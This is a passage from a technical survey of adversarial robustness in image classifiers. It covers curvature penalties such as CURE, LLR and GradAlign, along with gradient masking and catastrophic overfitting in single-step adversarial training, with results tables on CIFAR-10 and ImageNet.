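| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 66.44% | −1.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 78.80% | −3.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 83.68% | −3.12 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0% | 3.24 |
| ImageNet | Robust | 26.24% | 0.59 |
| ImageNet | Robust | 29.22% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | Robust | 34.96% | 0.17 |

The robust networks all have flatter boundaries than the ordinary ones. Sun also claims that curvature tracks how robust a network is, but among the robust networks in each group, the more robust ones do not consistently have flatter boundaries. Networks trained to cope with blur, noise and similar corruptions have only slightly flatter boundaries than the ordinary ImageNet network, with averages of 2.71 to 2.87.

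The curvature estimates are rough. The method chooses its plane by guessing which way the boundary faces, and in Sun's tests the guess was off by about 38 to 48 degrees. Using more queries to improve the guess lowered the average log curvature from 1.79 to 1.49, so the result depends partly on the plane. The curvature estimate has no sign, so it can't show whether the boundary curves around the image or away from it. It also describes distant parts of the boundary, since Paiton and colleagues found closer errors, within 0.25 of nearly every image, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

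The figures in the table come from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. For untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, the boundary of the ordinary ImageNet network was much flatter at the same distance, with an average curvature of −0.89 instead of 3.24. Yet untargeted attacks usually succeed faster, so Sun cautions against using estimated curvature to measure how easy a network is to attack.

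## Training networks to have low curvature

If low curvature makes networks robust, training a network for low curvature without using adversarial examples should protect it from attacks. Researchers have tried this by adding penalties during training and by designing smooth architectures.

### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this test with a method they called CURE, short for curvature regularisation. They started from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian, which is large if the loss curves strongly in any direction. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z, so one could estimate it from Hessian-vector products. But each direction costs an extra gradient, and only a few eigenvalues are large, so it would take many random directions to reduce them. CURE instead uses a single direction per image, along which the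 loss tends to curve strongly:

1. Compute the input gradient at the image x.
2. Replace each entry with its sign and scale the result to Euclidean length 1. This gives the direction z.
3. Compute the input gradient again at x + hz, a distance h along that direction.
4. Add a multiple of ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² to the training loss and update the weights.

CURE penalises the difference between the loss gradients at an input and at a second point on the line that an FGSM attack follows. Training on FGSM examples instead lowers the loss at such a point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later used a related penalty, GradAlign, to stabilise training on FGSM examples.

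Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to already trained networks for 20 passes through the data, raising the step size h from 0 to 1.5. They describe pixel values as running from 0 to 255, and on that scale h = 1.5 moves each pixel by only about 0.03. If h refers to a scale from 0 to 1, it moves each pixel by about 7 of the 255 brightness levels. The second reading seems more likely, because they wanted to measure curvature over the distance an attacker moves and tested the networks against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

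The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack and under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

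CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that the remaining gap might come from effects beyond second order or from poorly chosen settings. On SVHN, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a 10-step attack at 12/255 from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a reported 33% for adversarial training.

The penalty might only have masked the gradients, so the researchers tried stronger attacks on the wide network. With 40 or 100 steps of PGD, its accuracy was 41.1%, almost the same as with 20. They also used SPSA, an attack that doesn't need the network's gradients. If CURE had masked the gradients, SPSA should have found many adversarial examples that PGD missed, but it left accuracy higher, at 44.5%.

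During fine-tuning, curvature fell and accuracy under attack rose. The estimated sum of squared eigenvalues also fell, although the penalty acted on only one direction per image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that reduced curvature drives the robustness gained from adversarial training and is not just a by-product.

The experiment shows that a network can become robust without training on adversarial examples. It doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because training can also reduce CURE's penalty by making the loss less steep. If training halves the input gradient everywhere, the penalty falls by three quarters, but the loss is just as curved relative to its slope.

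### The local linearity regulariser

Qin and colleagues' local linearity regulariser (LLR) penalises both terms of their bound |g·d| + γ, where γ is the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. For each image, it starts from a random perturbation and takes a few gradient steps within the budget to maximise the error of the linear approximation. It then adds a multiple of the error at that point and a multiple of |g·d| to the training loss.

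PGD adversarial training also runs an inner search for each image, but it looks for the highest loss. Qin and colleagues found that LLR can work with a much shorter search. With two search steps, CIFAR-10 networks trained adversarially had no accuracy under the study's strongest attack, but those trained with LLR had 44.5% accuracy, even without the |g·d| term. One step was too few for either method.

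Penalising γ alone works because a small γ also limits the slope when the loss is cross-entropy, although in general a perfectly straight loss can be steep. Qin and colleagues proved this using a quadratic approximation, but a simpler argument needs no approximation. Cross-entropy is never negative. Suppose the loss at an image is 0.1 and the linear forecast for the FGSM step is a rise of 2. For the opposite step, the linear forecast of the loss is 0.1 − 2 = −1.9, but the true loss is at least zero, so γ must be at least 1.9.

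In general, the forecast rise can't exceed L(x) + γ, and the loss anywhere within the budget can't exceed 2(L(x) + γ). If L(x) and γ are both 0.1, the loss can't exceed 0.4, and a misclassification requires a loss of at least 0.69. So a network is robust at any image it classifies correctly and confidently if the loss is almost linear across the whole budget. The linear models in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument don't meet this condition, because a linear score can still give a strongly curved loss, as in the earlier logistic regression example, where γ was 4.93.

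Penalising the slope directly still helped. Without the |g·d| term, accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

The next table compares four methods on CIFAR-10 under increasingly strong attacks at 8/255. All networks are wide ResNets with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy. The two strongest attacks take 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points, and the last one targets every wrong class in turn.

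| Training | No attack | 20 gradient-sign steps | 200 steps, any wrong class | 200 steps, each wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training looks best under the weakest attack, but LLR does best under the strongest. Under that attack, a deeper network trained with LLR kept 52.81% accuracy, while a published CURE network kept only 37.57%. The published network scored about 8 points below Qin and colleagues' own CURE network in the table, and they attribute such improvements largely to a better learning-rate schedule. Training details can therefore matter more than the choice between CURE and adversarial training, which differ by about 3 points here.

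Against ImageNet perturbations of up to 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy on 1,000 test images, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 because LLR used two inner steps instead of thirty. At 16/255, both methods kept about 6%, and LLR was less accurate without an attack, at 51.2% compared with 64.1% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues doubted that 16/255 is a sensible limit for ImageNet, because one perturbation of that size erased the kerb beside a bobsled.

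### Tests with AutoAttack

Many defences have looked strong until someone attacked them properly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to evaluate defences more reliably. It combines two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, an attack that minimises the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds.

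They tested 49 networks from recent papers. For 13 of them, accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure, and for 8 it was more than 30 points below. The curvature methods fared much better:

| CIFAR-10 network, 8/255 | Published accuracy under attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| CURE, wide ResNet | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| LLR | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |

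CURE's accuracy fell about as much as that of standard adversarial training, and LLR was the only one of the 49 whose accuracy didn't fall. Square Attack alone left the wide CURE network with 47.69% accuracy and the LLR network with 60.01%, so the gradient-free attack was again the weaker one. The robustness of both methods appears to be real.

### Separating curvature from slope

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, tried to lower curvature without lowering the slope. They divided the Hessian's norm (the size of its largest eigenvalue) by the length of the gradient and called the result normalised curvature, which stays the same when the loss is scaled.

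They then proved an upper bound that splits a network's normalised curvature into contributions from its layers. Each layer contributes its own curvature, multiplied by how much the layers up to that point can magnify a change. Linear layers have no curvature, so all of it comes from the activation functions, and the linear layers can only magnify it. Srinivas and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with the function

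(1/β) ln((1 + e^{βx}) / 2)

which approaches ReLU as β grows and the straight line x/2 as β shrinks to zero. Training learns a β for each activation layer and penalises large values. The architecture also limits how much the linear layers can magnify a change.

The table gives average results for ResNet-18 networks on the test images of CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The last two columns show accuracy under PGD with Euclidean budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. All these networks are about 77% accurate without an attack.

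| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature architecture | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature architecture and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
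| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature architecture reduced normalised curvature to about a quarter of its original value without reducing the gradient norm, and the network became barely more robust. The softplus network showed the same pattern. The gradient penalty raised accuracy under attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.1 by more than 23 percentage points, although it left normalised curvature higher than in either of those networks.

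CURE reduced the gradient norm exactly as much as the gradient penalty did, and the two networks are about equally robust. The smaller gradient could therefore account for nearly all of CURE's benefit at these perturbation sizes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' claim that the benefit comes mainly from lower curvature needs at least this qualification.

Lower curvature helped once the gradient was short. Adding the low-curvature architecture to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 2.3 points at a budget of 0.1 and by 4.6 points at 0.2, even though the gradient was slightly longer. One would expect a larger gain at the larger budget, because the curvature term grows with the square of the distance.

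The quadratic bounds on the distance to an error predict a much larger effect for the low-curvature architecture alone than the experiment found. Putting the average gradient lengths and Hessian norms into the lower bound, with a required rise in loss of 0.7, gives a distance about two thirds larger than the ordinary network's. In the experiment, the low-curvature network's accuracy fell to the ordinary network's 37.6% at a budget only about 8% larger. The comparison is rough because it uses averages over very different images, but the discrepancy suggests that curvature measured at the image is a poor guide to curvature farther away.

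These budgets are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.2 spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than one brightness level. A max-norm budget of 8/255 allows perturbations almost nine times as long, and curvature may matter more at that distance.

Srinivas and colleagues say that low curvature is necessary for robustness. Their theorem limits how much the loss can change, given its slope and curvature, so it shows that a gentle slope and low curvature are together enough for robustness, but not that low curvature is necessary.

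A gradient penalty also tends to reduce curvature. Part of the loss's Hessian comes from softmax and grows with the gradients of the network's logits, so reducing those gradients shrinks that part. Srinivas and colleagues suggest this as one reason the gradient penalty cut normalised curvature by two thirds.

Mustafa and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a curvature penalty to a gradient penalty. They penalised both the gradient and the Hessian H of the difference between two class scores, without applying softmax. For each image and wrong class, a 10-step search finds the unit vector v that maximises ‖Hv‖, and training then reduces ‖Hv‖. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, the combined penalty gave more robust networks than a gradient penalty alone, but less robust ones than adversarial training at budgets up to 4.0. On MNIST, the combined penalty did better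 than the gradient penalty only at budgets above 4.0. They called these results preliminary.

Penalising only the slope of the loss can come close to adversarial training on large images. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, claimed competitive results with a gradient penalty estimated from finite differences. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a gradient penalty on unperturbed ImageNet photographs gave 52% accuracy under attack, using 60% of the computation needed for adversarial training with three steps of PGD, which gave 56%.

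The 2024 result depends on smooth activation functions, and the same penalty works much worse with ReLU. A likely reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly at the next kink, so a small gradient at the image does little to limit the loss beyond that kink. With smooth activation functions, the gradient changes gradually. If this is right, a gradient penalty works only if curvature is also limited, and a smooth activation function can limit it.

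### Smoother activation functions in adversarial training

Adversarial training already lowers both slope and curvature. Singla et al. (2021) tested whether activation functions with less curvature make adversarially trained networks even more robust, in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They measured curvature by the activation function's largest second derivative. In a network with one hidden layer, the input Hessian is proportional to these second derivatives, and their ResNet-18 experiments confirmed that more curved activation functions give larger Hessian eigenvalues.

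They trained each network on 10-step PGD examples at 8/255 and tested it with 20-step PGD. The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with the smooth functions in order of decreasing curvature. "Best" is the test accuracy at the point in training when accuracy under attack on separate validation images was highest.

| Activation function | Training images, final | Test images, final | Test images, best |
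|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (not smooth) | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| LiSHT | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

Less curved activation functions greatly reduced the gap between training and test accuracy, but they didn't raise the best test accuracy. SiLU was the least curved of the smooth functions, and its best test accuracy was the lowest of all. In a related experiment with an adjustable activation function, final test accuracy under attack rose from 45.24% to 50.63% as the function's curvature increased. The least curved version reached only 47.00% on the training images, so it was probably too inflexible to fit them.

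Kinks in the activation function had the same effect as smooth curvature. When Singla and colleagues halved the change in slope at ReLU's kink, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack shrank from 33 points to 4, while test accuracy fell by less than one point. Lower curvature thus prevented the network from overfitting to adversarial examples of its training images. This has some practical value when training runs to the end. On CIFAR-100, the final accuracy under attack was 24.29% with SiLU and 18.81% with ReLU, but stopping early gave almost 26% with either.

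### Curvature penalties and adversarial training today

Curvature penalties have not replaced adversarial training. In a 2020 evaluation, a network trained with LLR had 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 53.42% of a network from work on early stopping in adversarial training, but the best network had 59.53%. In 2024, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* still described adversarial training as the usual way to make models smooth around their inputs.

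Curvature penalties can also slow training. CURE needs two gradients with respect to the image at each training step, compared with about ten for strong adversarial training. But when Srinivas and colleagues timed them, CURE and adversarial training with three steps of PGD each took about five times as long as ordinary training.

Some recent work uses curvature penalties where adversarial training is hard to apply. *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a curvature penalty to dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images. A ResNet-18 trained on ten synthetic images for each of ten classes had 19.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 4.99% without the penalty. Adding adversarial training to the distillation instead gave 9.96% under AutoAttack, about the same as guessing,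 and only 12.81% without an attack. Adversarial training therefore failed in this setting, so the comparison does not show that curvature penalties are generally better.

Low-curvature training can also stabilise attributions, which estimate how much each pixel influenced a prediction. Many attributions rely on the input gradient, so they change quickly wherever the loss is strongly curved, even if the predicted label stays the same. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to images, gradients changed about ten times less in their low-curvature networks than in ordinary ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) found that explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower. It instead recommends choosing settings for ordinary training that limit the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which it links mathematically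 to curvature with respect to the input.

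## How training on single-step attacks fails

Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computation because every batch of images needs several extra gradients, whereas training on FGSM examples needs only one. FGSM training can work nearly as well while the loss stays close to linear within the perturbation budget, since FGSM then finds almost the worst perturbation. But the training itself can make the loss more curved, and the network then withstands FGSM but has no defence against PGD.

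### Two ways to lower the training loss

FGSM training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss at x + ε sign(g). Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that a flexible enough network can do this in two ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much, or it can bend its loss surface near the images so that FGSM finds only weak perturbations, although strong ones still exist. They called the second solution a degenerate minimum. It is possible because the weights determine both the attack and the network's response to it. They compared this solution to reward hacking, in which an AI agent meets its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

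In this example, the attacker may change a single pixel by up to 1 in either direction. The loss takes the following values and is linear between them.

| Change in the pixel | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.85 |

At the original image, the loss rises towards the left, so FGSM moves the pixel to −1. The loss there is 0.06, lower than at the original image, so training has almost nothing to correct. The adversarial example at +1 never enters the training data.

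This is gradient masking, and a small bend near the image is enough to cause it.

### The degenerate solution on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues found this solution in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on single-step examples with budgets up to 16/256. The attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. In a standard Inception v3, single-step and multi-step perturbations had an average cosine of 0.13, which is low but well above the roughly 0.002 typical of two random directions in an image of that size. In the adversarially trained network, the average was 0.02.

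The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 in the standard network to 0.17 in the network trained on single-step attacks. The loss was therefore steeper at the image, so flatness does not explain why gradient attacks were weak. The slope at the image had become a worse predictor of the loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

The table shows the error rates of both networks at a budget of 16/256.

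| Attack | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, gradient of a standard Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

An attacker without access to the trained network could do more damage than one who had access but took only one step. The network looks almost immune to its own single-step attack, but perturbations from Inception v4 raised its error to 36.3%, and those from three other networks raised it to between 35.2% and 35.9%. Training also made the network's own perturbations weaker against other networks. They gave Inception v4 an error of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the standard Inception v3.

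To escape the bent region, Tramèr and colleagues added a random step before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α sign(z), followed by x′ + (ε − α) sign(∇L(x′))

Here z is Gaussian noise and α is half the budget. The attack needs only one gradient, but it raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, more than two gradient steps did. The one-pixel example shows how this can happen. The first of two half-length gradient steps leads to −0.5, where the slope points back, so the second step returns to the original image. A random first step goes to +0.5 half the time, and the gradient there leads to the adversarial example at +1. Against another adversarially trained network, Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps were slightly stronger than the random-step attack.

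To remedy this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights. Training can't weaken these perturbations by changing the network's own gradient. This reduced the worst error that transferred perturbations caused in Inception v3 from 40.8% to 33.4%, and an attack with two gradient steps again became stronger than the random-step attack. The network was still vulnerable to multi-step attacks that used its own gradients.

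Gradient masking has other causes, and it can mislead even strong standard tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and noisy versions of the image. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the rule for combining predictions with a plain average and computed perturbations on this modified network, averaging the gradient over the noise. These perturbations reduced the original defence's accuracy to about 11%. As with Inception v3, perturbations from a network with more useful gradients exposed the masking.

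### A collapse within one epoch

FGSM training often makes a network moderately robust, then suddenly destroys that robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have seen a large improvement. The alignment between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point within the budget fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Wong, Rice and Kolter had named this kind of collapse catastrophic overfitting earlier in 2020.

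In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) observed the same change in a wide ResNet. After 4,000 training iterations, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts, but after 60,000, PGD raised it far more. In the final network, the loss no longer rose steadily as the FGSM step size increased. They proposed penalising differences between the network's logits on FGSM examples and its logits on multi-step examples.

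FGSM training starts well because the gradient is fairly steady around an image when the weights are random. The ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85 before training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that in a very wide random network with one convolutional layer, the alignment is at least 0.5 whatever the budget. Training can later lead to weights for which the gradient is no longer steady.

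Even a tiny network can collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which are small patterns of weights applied across the image. After the collapse, one filter resembled a Laplace filter, which amplifies fine noise because it compares each pixel with its neighbours. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

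On an unperturbed image, this filter's output was mostly negative, so the ReLU units after it were off. Weak random noise switched nearly half of them on. The gradient therefore came from a few patches at the original image and from many at the noisy copy. If 1% of patches are active on the original and 50% on the noisy copy, and all patches count equally, the cosine between the two gradients can't exceed √(0.01/0.5), or about 0.14.

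Random points are therefore enough to detect this failure, though they can miss curvature in ordinary networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify individual filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

### Why random starts only postpone it

Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point in the cube, taking a step of 1.25ε and clipping the result to the budget. They suggested this helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner of the cube, where FGSM's perturbations also lie. The resulting networks had 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the extra variety made no difference.

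They found a simpler explanation. Clipping leaves many pixels with less than the full change, which shortens the average perturbation to about 89% of the length of an FGSM step. The linear approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. Training with plain FGSM, using a step of 7/255 and no random start, gave 45.35% accuracy under attack, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts. A full step of 8/255 gave 36.35%. All three figures come from runs they stopped early to avoid a collapse.

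On CIFAR-10, random starts prevented the collapse at perturbation budgets up to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack fell to zero. In an earlier MNIST experiment, Tramèr and colleagues had trained a network on their own random-step attack. The network classified more than 90% of that attack's examples correctly, but only 18.0% of images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, GradAlign, targets the change in the gradient's direction:

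1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

Here η is a random perturbation within the budget, so the penalty is one minus the gradient alignment. Unlike CURE's penalty, it doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, so making the loss less steep doesn't reduce it. The training loss is the loss on FGSM examples plus a multiple of this penalty.

GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget up to 16/255, and in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. A 200-epoch run didn't collapse either. The networks came closer to the robustness of networks trained on ten-step PGD examples, but were still less robust.

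The penalty makes FGSM training about three times slower. It contains input gradients, so computing its gradient with respect to the weights requires differentiating through another gradient calculation, which is called double backpropagation.

GradAlign's benefit was less clear on ImageNet. FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so GradAlign had no collapse to prevent. At 6/255, FGSM training with random starts collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM training did not, the opposite of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these compute-intensive runs with different random seeds.

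### Whether local linearity is necessary

Catastrophic overfitting could not happen if the loss were perfectly linear within the budget. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary. The experimental evidence is limited, since it comes from a five-layer network whose robustness fell and later recovered at a budget of 16/255.

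Two other results support this conclusion. FGSM can find the worst perturbation even on a strongly curved loss, as it does in logistic regression. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that during the first 15 epochs, before it collapsed, a network trained with plain FGSM had about ten times the linearity error of one trained with their penalty.

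The collapse nevertheless involves some loss of linearity by definition, because FGSM can't fail where PGD succeeds if the loss is linear. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) found that the error of the linear approximation jumped at the moment of collapse, while it stayed negligible under TRADES. We can't tell from this timing alone whether the nonlinearity causes the collapse or is just another sign of it. Adding penalties on nonlinearity prevents the collapse in many settings, which is better evidence that nonlinearity plays a causal role.

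### Cheaper penalties

Li and Yu penalised the error of the linear approximation directly. Their method took 1.5 minutes per epoch, compared with 1.3 for plain FGSM training and 3.3 for GradAlign. It reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack when combined with a rule that keeps the training loss from getting too close to zero, while GradAlign reached 44.1%. Li and Yu claim robustness similar to ten-step adversarial training at 3% of the computation. Each epoch takes about 11% as long as one of ten-step TRADES, and the rest of the saving comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 100.

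Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoided double backpropagation with a method called ELLE, which uses only values of the loss. For each image, ELLE picks two random points in the cube, xₐ and x_b, and a third point x_c on the line between them:

x_c = (1 − α)xₐ + αx_b

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1. If the loss is linear, its value at x_c equals the same weighted average of its values at the other two points. ELLE penalises the squared difference between the loss at x_c and this average.

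For a quadratic loss, the difference has size α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative along xₐ − x_b. In the earlier two-pixel example at ε = 0.5, the loss changes by an average of −0.5 at the corners (−,−) and (+,+) but by zero at their midpoint, so the test detects an error of 0.5. Two points that differ in only one pixel would show no error, because that loss curves only when both pixels change. In a ReLU network, the test can also detect kinks between the points.

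A second version, ELLE-A, turns the penalty on when the error rises more than two standard deviations above its average so far, then gradually reduces the penalty. The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for FGSM training with different penalties.

| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CURE penalty | 43.60% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% |
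| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% |
| Ten-step PGD, no penalty | 46.95% | 24.77% |

All four penalties prevented a complete collapse, and their results were similar. A full training run took 6.29 minutes with ELLE, 15.89 with GradAlign and 5.06 with plain FGSM. However, ELLE needs more memory because it evaluates three extra points per image. At the larger budget, all the single-step methods were far behind PGD training.

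Longer training can bring the collapse back. After 200 epochs, a wide ResNet trained with N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise to the images before the FGSM step, had 0% accuracy under PGD at 26/255. The same network trained with ELLE, a linearity penalty, had 14.25%. At 8/255, N-FGSM did better than ELLE, 41.86% to 39.41%. A linearity penalty can therefore reduce robustness in settings where training would not have collapsed without it.

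### Explanations since 2025

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that for some training images, the single-step attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, as in the one-pixel example. A few of these abnormal examples appear before the collapse, so they can serve as a warning sign. The thesis proposes a penalty on them that adds little computation and eliminated the collapse in its experiments.

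*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern in the training data that a network learns to associate with a particular output. In this account, the network overfits to patterns in the FGSM perturbations and neglects the informative features of the images. This could explain what the network learns when it stops resisting other attacks, and is compatible with a loss that curves near the images. *SORA* (2026) instead changes the attack by using second-order information during fast adversarial training.

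Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, asks why training doesn't correct catastrophic overfitting once it starts. Pan saved a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. With an average of the network's recent weights, accuracy under PGD stayed at 44% to 46%.

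Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the FGSM examples along the way. The training loss never changed by more than 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. Because the training loss is nearly level along this path from the robust solution to the degenerate one, training does little to move the weights back.

This account fits the one based on curvature. In more frequent measurements, the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. PGD accuracy dropped only afterward, so the gradient had become a worse approximation of the PGD direction before the network lost its robustness. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so weak multi-step attacks did not reveal the collapse.

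As a remedy, Pan resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Resetting alone doesn't fix plain FGSM training, in which the average eventually drifts too. Pan therefore also penalizes differences between the logits for the original and perturbed images.

The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation across runs. The results for all methods except Pan's come from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), by Pan and Xin Yao. It compares more than twenty fast methods using the same architectures and training settings.

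| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% |
| Penalty on abnormal examples | 47.38 ± 0.18% | 22.74 ± 1.17% | 8.74 ± 11.65% |
| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 27.15 ± 0.04% | 20.47 ± 0.11% |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
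| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

Plain FGSM does better here than in the earlier experiments because the benchmark keeps the weights with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which can come from before the collapse. Even so, ELLE's very large spread on CIFAR-10 suggests that at least one run ended with almost no robustness. The same ELLE networks averaged 39.77% accuracy under another strong attack, about 7 points higher than under AutoAttack. For every other method in the table, the two attacks' results on CIFAR-10 differed by at most 0.2 points. ELLE's larger gap is a likely sign of masked gradients, and it contradicts the claim that ELLE reliably prevents the collapse. The penalty on abnormal examples had a similar problem on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign, the slower method from 2020, was more consistent.

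Two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none collapsed with them, although only one run triggered any. Pan notes that four successful runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In another collapsed run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images, so it would not have triggered a reset. Pan's method took 1.05 hours, about half as long as PGD training.

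## Why a perturbation for one model fools another

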